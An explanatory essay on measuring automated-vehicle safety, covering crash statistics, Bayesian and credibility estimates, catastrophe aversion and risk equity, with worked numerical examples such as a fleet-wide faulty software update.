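The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Sixty-four of the crashes that passed this test, or might have, involved driverless Waymo cars. Over about 50 million miles, that is a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas, again excluding freeways. The intervals show how quickly certainty disappears once analysts divide the crashes into categories:

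| Crashes | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Single-vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

For cyclists, the true rate could be anywhere from well under half the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo's larger record is more reassuring. It includes nine crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with the 65 implied by the benchmark.

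None of the automated vehicles in the IIHS data had a fatal crash. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about one fatal crash every 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving Waymo's 50 million miles would average 1.1 fatal crashes, and would have none about one time in three. By the rule of three, Waymo's record of no fatal crashes is compatible with a rate up to 2.7 times the human rate.

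Teoh and colleagues also found that the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone inside the car. Part of the fall in injuries therefore comes from carrying fewer people. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside its cars, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the car, have fallen by about as much as injuries. That is a good answer to the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the benefit, though they may explain some of it.

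The IIHS comparison still depends on Waymo for the mileage, which other operators do not publish in enough detail. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage data because it compares only the mix of crash types, so it can include every company that reports crashes to the federal regulator. This method could show that one type makes up an unusually large share of a company's crashes, but not whether that type has become more common per mile. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but considers the federal data system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

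*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) disputes that the question is settled, and Quartz (2026) reports calls for more independent evaluation. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans concluded that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, which disputes the finding, one incident accounts for a third of the statistical case. If there were three incidents in all, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4, even with a perfect benchmark, so the count is weak evidence of either danger or safety.

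### Adding earlier evidence

Developers and regulators usually have evidence besides road miles, such as simulations or the record of a similar system. Bayesian methods express it as a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown rate, and revise that distribution as new data arrive. For rare events, one common kind of prior works as though someone had already seen a deaths in b miles. After k deaths in n further miles, the estimated rate is

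(a + k) / (b + n)

Suppose the engineers in the invented country start from an estimate of one death of the new kind in 1,480 million miles, which matches the forecast of 50 a year. A sceptical regulator starts from one in 74 million, which would mean 1,000 a year. The fleet then drives 20 million miles without such a death. The engineers' estimate becomes one in 1,500 million miles, or 49 deaths a year, and the regulator's becomes one in 94 million, or 787 a year. After adding the 500 familiar deaths to each forecast, the engineers would release the system and the regulator would refuse, although both used the same data and formula.

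The prior hardly matters once n is many times b, which for the engineers would mean more than ten billion miles. With 271 million clean miles in total, the regulator's estimate falls to about 214 deaths a year. That is still five times the engineers' estimate, but the regulator and the engineers would now both expect the system to save lives, so they can agree on a release long before they agree on the rate.

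Insurers use a similar weighted average and call the weight on new data its credibility. In the engineers' case, the first 20 million miles have a weight of 20/1,500, or 1.3%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies credibility weighting to automated car insurance, using Waymo's published mileage.

The method fails when the prior is based on little evidence. An earlier software version's record is a reasonable starting point for a small update, but it is misleading if the update introduces a new fault. For a harm with no history, the prior is mostly opinion. The developer usually knows the system best but also has the most to gain from a low estimate.

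### Predicting deaths from milder events

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates faster and can be used to estimate the rate of fatal crashes without waiting for deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 67 crashes with non-fatal injuries for every fatal one. Waymo's cars had 14 injury crashes over the same period. If the human ratio applied to them, they would have about one fatal crash per 240 million miles, roughly a fifth of the human rate.

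The ratio may not carry over, especially for a new kind of harm. Koopman and Widen question how accurate such predictions will be, partly because a common-cause failure could produce a cluster of severe crashes with no matching history of mild ones. A tally of minor collisions would not have predicted one incident they describe, in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the person and pulled over with the pedestrian underneath.

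Simulation can also miss new kinds of harm. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about familiar kinds of fatal crashes, but the test includes only crashes that human drivers have already had.

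Near misses are more direct evidence of a new harm. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* recommends monitoring them and correcting their causes, which can build confidence faster than losses occur if near misses are much more common than crashes. This works for a car that often stops just short of road workers, but it won't help with a fault that first appears when a defective update reaches every car overnight.

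### Writing scenarios for harms with no history

When there are no events or near misses to count, analysts can try to imagine the harm in detail. The American government's terrorism insurance programme requires this of insurers. In 2024 it asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

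*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes running this exercise regularly for the most advanced AI models. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and the teams repeat the process. Over time, this identifies events that have not yet happened and that nobody had previously imagined.

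The underlying model comes from insurance. The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event.

The same procedure could help with driverless cars. Koopman and Widen mention an overloaded mobile network that stranded a group of driverless taxis during a concert, and ask what would happen in an earthquake. Scenario writers could specify how many taxis stop, which hospital routes they block and how long it takes to move them. If the underwriters then expected such an event to happen once in fifty years and cause 200 deaths from delayed treatment, it would add four expected deaths a year to the sum. Those losses could be fat-tailed, meaning that very rare events account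 for much of the average. The estimate would then depend heavily on the worst case anyone had thought to include.

Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to restrain alarm as well as complacency, since someone who predicts a disaster has to explain each step and then hear how likely an underwriter thinks it is. But the probabilities are still judgements, with no record of similar events to check them against. Vivid detail can also make a story more convincing while making it less probable, because every added detail is one more thing that has to happen. And the process cannot eliminate what Carpenter and colleagues call deep ambiguity, because a catastrophe that none of the writers thinks of still counts as zero in the calculation.

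## Preferences about how deaths are spread across outcomes

People would still disagree about rare disasters even if they knew every probability exactly. By expected value, a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths is as bad as ten certain deaths. Some people think authorities should try harder to prevent the disaster, and others would rather prevent the ten deaths.

### Catastrophe aversion

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, describe a catastrophe as a bunching of deaths. They compare risks with the same expected number of deaths, so any preference between them must come from how the deaths are spread across outcomes. A mean-preserving spread makes a distribution more dispersed without changing its average. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less dispersed distribution, catastrophe acceptance is a preference for the more dispersed one, and a neutral person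 is indifferent.

The exact definition uses a function f(d), the value of an outcome with d deaths. f is concave if each further death lowers the value by at least as much as the one before. If two distributions have the same mean, the first is more catastrophic than the second if its expected value of f(d) is no higher than the second's for every concave f.

The American president and vice-president do not fly together, so that a single crash cannot kill both. Suppose every flight has a 1% chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard. If they share a plane, there is a 1% chance that both die. If they fly apart, there is a 1.98% chance that exactly one dies and a 0.01% chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way. Someone averse to catastrophe would have them fly apart, although this nearly doubles the chance that at least one of them dies.

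The same person might want a family to fly together. Rheinberger and Treich quote the economist Thomas Schelling on a family of four choosing among four planes, one of which is defective. Each member has the same chance of survival however the family splits up, but if they all board one plane, it is very unlikely that some will be left to mourn the others.

Catastrophe aversion differs from minimising variance. A mean-preserving spread always increases variance, but one distribution can have a higher variance than another with the same mean without being a mean-preserving spread of it. For example, suppose one car design causes either 80 or 120 deaths a year, with equal chances, and a second causes 100 deaths in 98% of years, 50 in 1% and 150 in 1%. Both average 100. Minimising variance favours the second design, which has a variance of 50 against 400 for the first, but minimising the worst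 case favours the first, which never causes more than 120 deaths a year. Neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other, so catastrophe aversion alone does not decide between them.

A rule based only on the size of the worst outcome also leaves out how likely that outcome is. It ranks the president's two travel plans equally, since two people could die under either. Someone averse to catastrophe considers the probabilities of the worst outcome, the second worst, the third worst and so on.

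### A fleet with a common cause of failure

In another invented example, a company can release one of two designs of automated car. Design A causes about 100 deaths a year in unrelated crashes. Design B causes about 90, but each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a faulty update kills 10,000 more people.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in an ordinary year | about 100 | about 90 |
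| Deaths in a year with the faulty update | – | about 10,090 |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 316 |

Design A's deaths are independent, so the standard deviation is about √100 = 10. For design B, the possible disaster dominates:

√(90 + 0.001 × 0.999 × 10,000²) ≈ 316

Design B is a mean-preserving spread of design A, so anyone averse to catastrophe prefers A. But there is a 99% chance that ten years pass without the faulty update, and B would then look both safer and slightly steadier than A in the company's records.

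The disaster is a common-cause failure. Unlike a worn sensor, which endangers one car, a software fault is present in every car that has received the update. The update could kill 10,000 people if, for example, it reached five million cars and caused a fatal crash in one of every 500 before the company could stop it.

Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, compares three risks to a group of 1,000 people. In each, every person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying in a given year, so the expected number of deaths is one.

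| How the risk arises | Chance that anyone dies | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Each person has a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of dying | 63% | 1 |
| There is a 1-in-10 chance that everyone faces a 1-in-100 risk | 10% | 3.2 |
| There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies | 0.1% | 31.6 |

If one event decides everyone's fate, one death means that all 1,000 people have died. The case in the middle row resembles a software version that may contain a hidden defect, which would make every journey somewhat more dangerous without causing every car to crash.

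Data on individual cars cannot show which of these patterns applies. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, give the example of three buildings in an earthquake zone, each with a one-in-three chance of collapse. The expected number of collapses is one, but a planner who knows only these chances cannot tell whether exactly one building would collapse in every earthquake or all three would collapse together in one earthquake out of three. More correlation between individual risks often makes the total risk more catastrophic, and Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, work out the conditions under which it does.

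Companies can reduce the danger by sending an update to a few cars first. If design B's update went to 1% of the fleet and the company noticed the fault before updating the rest, the disaster would kill 100 people instead of 10,000. The expected number of deaths per year would fall from 100 to 90.1 and the standard deviation from 316 to 10, so a neutral planner and a catastrophe-averse one would both approve of the staged release. The precaution fails if the fault stays hidden until a later event, such as a power cut, triggers it in every car at once.

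### Objectives that penalise spread

A company can penalise spread by letting the badness of an outcome grow faster than the number of deaths, for example by counting d deaths as d^γ with γ greater than 1. The result depends heavily on γ. With γ = 1.1, design B is about 5% worse than design A. With γ = 2, B is about eleven times as bad, and the company would have to reject it even if it caused no ordinary deaths. B would then kill ten people a year on average instead of 100, but its score would be 0.001 × 10,000², or 100,000, while A's would be about 100², or 10,000.

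*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) argues that no formula based on the number of deaths alone is adequate, partly because an accident can signal future trouble. For example, a crash that kills two people may matter more than one that kills 20 if only the first reveals a fault in every car.

Some regulators nevertheless use such formulas. Several European countries limit how often accidents with d or more deaths may happen, and the allowed frequency can fall faster than d rises. If γ is 2, an accident ten times as deadly may happen only a hundredth as often. Another criterion adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected number of deaths. With a multiple of two, design A scores 120 and design B scores 732. Rheinberger and Treich object that these criteria lack a good theoretical foundation.

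Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of years. For design A, that is about 128 deaths. For design B, a tenth of the worst 1% are disaster years with 10,090 deaths and the rest average about 117, so the overall average is about 1,100. Value at risk, a simpler measure, is the number of deaths exceeded in only 1% of years. It is about 124 for A and 113 for B, so B looks better on this measure because the disaster is too rare to affect the threshold.

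Planners choose the cut-off for conditional value at risk. Over the worst 0.1% of years, the average for design B rises to about 10,090 deaths. A planner who considered only that average would prefer a design that killed 5,000 people every year to design B. The measure is therefore useful only alongside the expected number of deaths.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a different approach, which puts extra weight on the worse outcomes without treating any death as worse than another. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out her formula for risk-weighted expected utility. Arrange the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let pₖ be the probability of an outcome at least as good as xₖ. Then

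REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here u is the value of an outcome, and the function r represents the decision-maker's attitude to risk. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements count for less than they would under expected utility, so bad outcomes count for more.

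Suppose that each death counts as −1 and, for simplicity, that ordinary years do not vary. Design A then scores −100. Design B's worst outcome is 10,090 deaths, and there is a 99.9% chance of doing better by 10,000, so its score is

−10,090 + 0.999² × 10,000 ≈ −110

The rare disaster counts as about 20 deaths instead of 10. Squaring the probability has the same effect as drawing two years at random and counting only the worse one, which makes a disaster about twice as likely to be counted.

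This penalty is much milder than squaring the number of deaths. It at most doubles the weight of a rare disaster, so design B is better once its ordinary deaths fall below 80. Buchak suggests that a person could reasonably care about the worse half of the possibilities five times as much as the better half, but not much more. If r is a power of p, that ratio makes the disaster count as about 26 deaths.

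### What people say they prefer

Many agencies give extra weight to large accidents on the assumption that society is averse to them. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, tested this assumption with two tasks involving between one and 100 possible deaths. Neither lay people nor hazard experts were risk-averse. In the task on road accidents, participants' choices fitted a γ of about 0.84, so an accident that killed 100 people carried about the same weight as 48 accidents that each killed one.

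Most other studies have had similar results. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from surveys and experiments about risks to life, of which 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. When Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300, more than 70% chose to reduce those that kill one. In a 1995 study of the London Underground, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people to compare 25–30 deaths in one accident with the same number in separate accidents. The separate accidents seemed worse to 67% of them, and the single accident to 20%.

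One exception is Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk*. They asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and a separate 1-in-100 risk for each member of the group. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but the separate risks carry a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of the 118 participants, 100 chose the certain death. Keller and Sarin later repeated the test with 53 people, and 42 preferred the separate risks.

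The other two findings of aversion come from particular settings. Hubert and colleagues found strong aversion among 22 senior French administrators, whose answers may reflect their responsibility for local safety. Itaoka and colleagues found it in choices about nuclear accidents that could kill between 4,000 and 20,000 people. Nuclear accidents are rare and frightening, and people have little control over them, so this aversion may reflect dread as much as the number of deaths.

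Wording alone can reverse which option most people choose. Tversky and Kahneman asked people in 1981 to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One was certain to save 200 and let 400 die, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the options were described only by lives saved, 72% chose the certain result, but when they were described only by deaths, 78% chose the gamble. In Druckman's 2001 version, which included both lives saved and deaths, 43% chose the certain result.

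In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo avoids this problem by stating the fate of everyone at risk, and asks what is morally required rather than what people prefer. In one case, a captain can save 45 of 50 people for certain or attempt a rescue with a 90% chance of saving all 50. In another, a bystander can disperse a toxic gas or concentrate it on a few people. Participants could say that the certain option was required, that the gamble was required, or that either was permissible. In both cases, the fewest participants said that the certain option was required. But about half of the 400 participants failed an attention check, leaving 201 with usable answers, and the differences between the three verdicts were not statistically significant.

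Some of the studies measure something other than attitudes to catastrophe. Keller and Sarin asked participants to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each with a 10% risk of death, or treat only half, leaving 50 people with a 5% risk and 50 with a 15% risk. All but one of 53 participants chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable, but the difference is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00 rather than 2.96. The participants almost always chose the option they also called fairer, so fairness is the more likely explanation.

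All the choices were hypothetical, most participants were American or European, and most studies put fewer than 1,000 lives at stake. Attitudes may change with scale. *Is human life worth peanuts?* found that people took fewer risks with 600 lives than with six, however the question was worded. People may also find it hard to respond to large numbers. In the four experiments of *The Risks We Dread*, people feared a disaster more when it threatened 100 people than when it threatened ten, but no more when it threatened 1,000 than when it threatened 100.

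The evidence is even less informative about a faulty software update. Rheinberger's participants said that planners should be held responsible for repeated small accidents, but they regarded rare large ones as random acts. They might not see 10,000 deaths as random if the cause was an update that a company wrote and sent out. The surveys undermine the claim that the public generally wants large accidents to count for more, but they do not show whether large accidents should count for more.

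### Should a planner be neutral?

The main argument for neutrality is again that each life counts equally. If 10,000 deaths in one night are worse than 10,000 deaths spread over a century, then a death seems to matter more when it happens alongside others. Linnerooth-Buyer reports that some critics find this morally repugnant. Lichtenstein and colleagues, for example, hold that officials are morally obliged to save as many lives as their resources allow.

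Economists can reach the same conclusion by asking what people would pay to be safer. In Linnerooth-Buyer's three cases, each person has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. If people care only about their own chance of survival, they would pay the same to remove any of the three risks. She replies that people may also dislike having one event decide the fate of a whole group, particularly when they have no control over it. She considers this dislike easier to defend than giving deaths extra weight because there are many of them. But that dislike does not favour design A very strongly, because passengers have no control over either car.

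Aversion to catastrophe can lead to more deaths on average. Suppose design B's ordinary deaths fell from 90 to 85 a year, making its expected toll 95. A planner who used Buchak's formula with squared probabilities would still choose design A, even though it would cause five more deaths a year on average. But no planner can count on that average. In the original example, there is a 98% chance that B causes about 200 fewer deaths than A over 20 years and a 2% chance that it causes about 9,800 more. Thoma's argument for risk neutrality offers little reassurance here because it relies on many independent risks.

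The best reason for giving large losses extra weight is that they cause further harm. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* estimated that more Americans died on the road because they avoided flying after the 2001 attacks than died as passengers on the four hijacked planes. A disaster with automated cars could have a similar effect. If it led to a two-year ban, and human drivers caused 1,000 deaths a year where design B caused 90, the ban would lead to 1,820 more deaths. Given the 1-in-1,000 chance of the disaster, that adds about 1.8 expected deaths a year to the original ten.

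Large losses can also damage the institutions that people need for recovery. Rheinberger and Treich note that a company may not have enough money to compensate the victims of a very large accident, which also weakens its incentive to prevent one. Still larger events could stop courts and insurers from working. Even two deaths can be much more than twice as bad as one. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* describes a remote village that would struggle to replace its only two doctors. If both died instead of one, the loss would be not just a tragedy but a catastrophe for everyone who depends on them.

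A neutral planner can accept all these reasons, because the further harms already belong in the expected total. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* goes further and argues that N deaths are at least N times as bad for society as one, based on general principles of risk aversion that also explain why people buy insurance. But insurance makes sense largely because an extra dollar matters less the more money someone has. There is no clear equivalent for lives once the planner has counted the further harms, at least for losses well short of extinction.

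### Choosing cautiously for others

Buchak gives another argument for caution, which is about deciding for other people. Suppose an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave moderate pain at worst. Buchak thinks one should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely or one knows the acquaintance is willing to take the risk. Her general rule is to follow other people's attitudes to risk when one knows them, and otherwise to choose as cautiously as a reasonable person might.

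The same question arises for AI agents, which act for their users with little supervision. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* examines how far such an agent should share its user's attitude to risk, and warns that a reckless agent could expose its developer to legal and moral liability. A developer might let each user choose how cautious an agent should be with the user's own money, but this approach does not work for passengers of an automated fleet, because a faulty update also endangers everyone else on the road.

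Mogensen objects that respect for people's attitudes to risk cannot justify applying caution to total welfare, because the two can favour different choices. In his example, two people can either each have a welfare of 5 for certain or face a coin toss that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The toss raises total welfare from 10 to 11 whichever way it lands, so someone who is cautious only about the total chooses it. But if both people square probabilities as in Buchak's formula, each values the toss at 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 and prefers the certain 5.

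His objection also weakens the case for choosing design A out of respect for cautious road users. If both designs spread the risk across the population in the same way, each person has the same chance of dying in a given year under either design. Someone who cares only about surviving the year therefore has no reason to prefer A, however cautious they are.

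## Preferences about how risk is spread across people

If two designs of automated car put different people in danger, even someone who cares only about surviving the year has a reason to prefer one of them. Flood defences raise the same issue. *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) describes a city that can build a levee that makes one neighbourhood completely safe and leaves the rest unprotected, or a longer system that reduces the danger everywhere without removing it. Many people would consider the longer system fairer even if the expected number of deaths were the same.

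### Risk equity and risk transfer

Risk equity is a preference for more equal individual chances of death when the expected number of deaths is the same. Bernard and colleagues define it in terms of shifting some probability of death from a person at higher risk to a person at lower risk, without reversing which of them is in more danger. For example, moving ten percentage points from someone with a 20% risk to someone with no risk leaves both with 10%. The risk analyst L. A. Cox objected that people cannot transfer a risk of death as they can transfer income. Bernard and colleagues reply that no one has to transfer anything, as long as there is a choice between policies that expose people to different risks.

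A risk transfer lowers total risk but raises the risk of an identifiable group. The standard example, from Noah Goodall, is an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Suppose these are yearly figures for a country of 50 million people. The average person's chance of dying in a car falls by 1 in 50,000, and the average chance of dying on foot rises by 1 in 500,000. Someone who rides and walks an average amount is safer overall, but someone who walks that much and rides less than a tenth of the average amount is worse off.

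Goodall's vehicle might even make risks more equal. Suppose occupants and pedestrians are separate groups of the same size, and 3,000 occupants and 1,000 pedestrians died each year before the vehicle was introduced. With the vehicle, 2,000 occupants and 1,100 pedestrians would die, so the risks would be much closer. The pedestrians could still complain that they are in more danger so that other people can be safer, and moral philosophers disagree about how much that complaint should count. If instead 2,000 occupants and 3,000 pedestrians had died before, the new figures would be 1,000 and 3,100, and the pedestrians could also complain that the vehicle had widened the gap.

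Some risk may shift from richer people to poorer ones. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey expects automated cars to belong mostly to wealthier people for some time. If companies programmed these cars always to protect their own occupants, more of the remaining danger would fall on people in ordinary cars. In one of his cases, a bus has swerved into the path of an automated car on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff along with 30 passengers. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its only occupant has a 10% chance of dying.

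The choice is between about 28 expected deaths and less than half of one. Someone who only wanted to minimise deaths would also choose the wall, so the case is a good argument against favouring occupants but does not show that fairness needs a separate place in the calculation. Berkey thinks fairness does need one. He holds that no company may be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants, but that once one does, the others are probably permitted to follow. That would be weak protection, since most people would prefer to buy such a car, according to a 2016 American survey he cites.

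### Equal chances and equal outcomes

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that fairness can depend on people's chances as well as on what happens to them. If two people have equal claims to something they cannot share, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them, although one person goes without either way. Expected utility calculated from outcomes alone cannot capture this, because a coin toss between two equally good outcomes has the same expected utility as either outcome. Anyone who agrees with Diamond therefore has to treat people's chances as mattering in themselves.

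Keeney and Winkler, in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), call the fairness of people's chances of dying ex ante equity and the fairness of the eventual deaths ex post equity. Their utility model includes both, along with the number of deaths.

Two examples from Gajdos and colleagues show that plans can be equal in one kind of equity and differ in the other. In one, a hurricane may strike either of two cities with 50 inhabitants each. The government can fully protect one city, or divide its budget and halve the danger to both. Both plans have the same probability of 50 deaths and the same probability of none, but only the divided budget gives everyone the same chance of survival.

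In the other example, a boat with four passengers is sinking and the lifeboat holds two. The captain can draw lots for the places, so that exactly two people die, or let all four aboard, with a 50% chance that the lifeboat sinks and everyone drowns. Each passenger has a 50% chance of survival either way. Someone averse to catastrophe would draw lots, and someone who wants people to share the same fate would let everyone aboard.

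The practical question about automated cars is how equal people's chances of dying on the road should be. Equal outcomes are not a sensible aim, because the whole population would have to either survive or die.

### Keeney's theorem

In 1980, two years before Hammerton and colleagues published their survey under the same main title, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that risk equity conflicts with catastrophe aversion. The proof for two people is short. Let p₁ and p₂ be their chances of dying, and suppose that the risks are independent. Let u(d) be the value of an outcome with d deaths. The probability that both die is p₁p₂, the probability that exactly one dies is p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂, and the probability that neither dies is 1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁p₂. Multiplying each probability by the value of its outcome and collecting terms gives the expected utility:

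EU = u(0) + (p₁ + p₂) × [u(1) − u(0)] + p₁p₂ × [u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)]

If the sum of the two risks is fixed, so is the expected number of deaths, and the first two terms stay the same however the risk is divided. Only the product p₁p₂ can change, and it is largest when the risks are equal. Someone who prefers equal risks must therefore have a utility function for which u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2) is positive. That is the same as

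½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1)

In other words, a coin toss between no deaths and two deaths has to be better than one certain death. This preference is risk-seeking about the number of deaths, whereas catastrophe aversion requires preferring the one certain death.

Suppose one of two people has a 20% risk of dying and the other has none. There is an 80% chance that nobody dies and a 20% chance that one person does. If each has a 10% risk instead, there is an 81% chance that nobody dies, an 18% chance that one person dies and a 1% chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both cases, but sharing the risk makes it possible for both to die.

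The same formula shows that people can choose equal risks without caring about fairness. Participants in Rheinberger's road accident task behaved as though d deaths counted as d^0.84, so two deaths counted as only 1.79. The last bracket is then 2 − 1.79 = 0.21. Since this is positive, the way these participants count deaths should be enough to make them prefer the 10% risks.

For independent risks, Keeney's result holds in groups of any size, but the conflict is tiny when individual risks are small. Suppose a new kind of fault causes 50 expected deaths a year. If all the risk falls on 50,000 road workers, each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. If it is spread over 50 million people, each has a one-in-a-million chance. Spreading the risk raises the standard deviation of the number of deaths only from 7.068 to 7.071. Even someone strongly averse to catastrophe could accept that increase in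 return for removing nearly all the extra danger to road workers.

The theorem also applies only to utility functions that depend just on the number of deaths. A planner who counts each person's chance of dying separately, as Keeney and Winkler do, can value equal risks and also want to avoid catastrophes, but must then decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### When one program drives every car

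Bernard and colleagues drop the assumption of independence. In the formula, the product p₁p₂ becomes the probability that both people die, which is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two risks. Equal risks can then lead to very different results:

| Individual risks | How the deaths are linked | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0% | Only one person is at risk | 80% | 20% | 0% |
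| 10% and 10% | They never die together | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% and 10% | Independent | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 10% and 10% | They always die together | 90% | 0% | 10% |

If the two people can never die together, dividing the risk equally between them does not change the distribution of the number of deaths. That assumption is realistic for a single manoeuvre, since a car that might hit a cyclist on its left or a pedestrian on its right will seldom hit both.

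Equalising risks can make a catastrophe less likely. Bernard and colleagues start with two people who face independent risks of 50% and 25%, which gives a 12.5% chance that both die. They then equalise the risks at 37.5% each. If the new arrangement also ensures that the two never die together, it is both fairer and less catastrophic. The chance that both die falls only if the correlation drops from zero to below about −0.07. Keeney's conflict remains whenever the correlation stays the same or rises. With more than two people, there is no general rule if the change also alters how the other people's risks are linked.

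Automation is likely to raise the correlation between different people's risks. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system, which could make risks more equal by evening out differences in driving skill, but could also have a bug that makes it fail in every car on the same day.

A fleet that runs a single program can spread risk perfectly equally and still be prone to catastrophe. Suppose the 50 expected deaths come from a 10% yearly chance of a software fault that kills 500 people, who could be anyone in the country. Each of the 50 million inhabitants still has a one-in-a-million risk, but the standard deviation of yearly deaths is about 150 instead of 7. The extra danger of a catastrophe comes almost entirely from the shared program, not from the equal spread of risk.

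Using more than one program would reduce that danger without making individual risks less equal. If two unrelated programs each drove half the cars, and each had a 10% chance of a fault that killed 250 people, the expected number of deaths would still be 50. The chance of 500 deaths would fall from 10% to 1%, though the chance of at least one fault would rise to 19%. The advantage would shrink if both programs depended on the same maps or sensors.

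### A planner that weighs fairness

Engineers can also build a concern for equity into each car's software. The planner, the program that chooses the car's path, shifts risk between people whenever it sets how much room to leave a cyclist. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) presents a planner that distributes this risk according to explicit principles.

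The planner generates many paths and estimates the risk that each poses to every road user it has detected. This risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate accounts for speed, mass, and the angle and place of impact, but not age or sex. Mass matters because the lighter party's speed changes more in a collision. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 94% of the collision speed and the car's by 6%.

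The planner rejects paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless it has no alternative. It compares the remaining paths by their cost, which includes comfort and progress towards the destination as well as risk. The risk part of the cost is

J = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

Each w is a weight. J_B, the term for total risk, is the average risk to all road users. J_E, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between any two of them. J_M, the term for the worst-off person, is the greatest harm anyone might suffer, however improbable. The planner raises this harm to a power of at least 1, which reduces its influence. J_R gives less weight to the risk to people responsible for the danger, such as a cyclist who breaks a traffic rule.

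Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of weights to social consensus. They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They gave all the principles equal weight except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They compared this "ethical" planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk.

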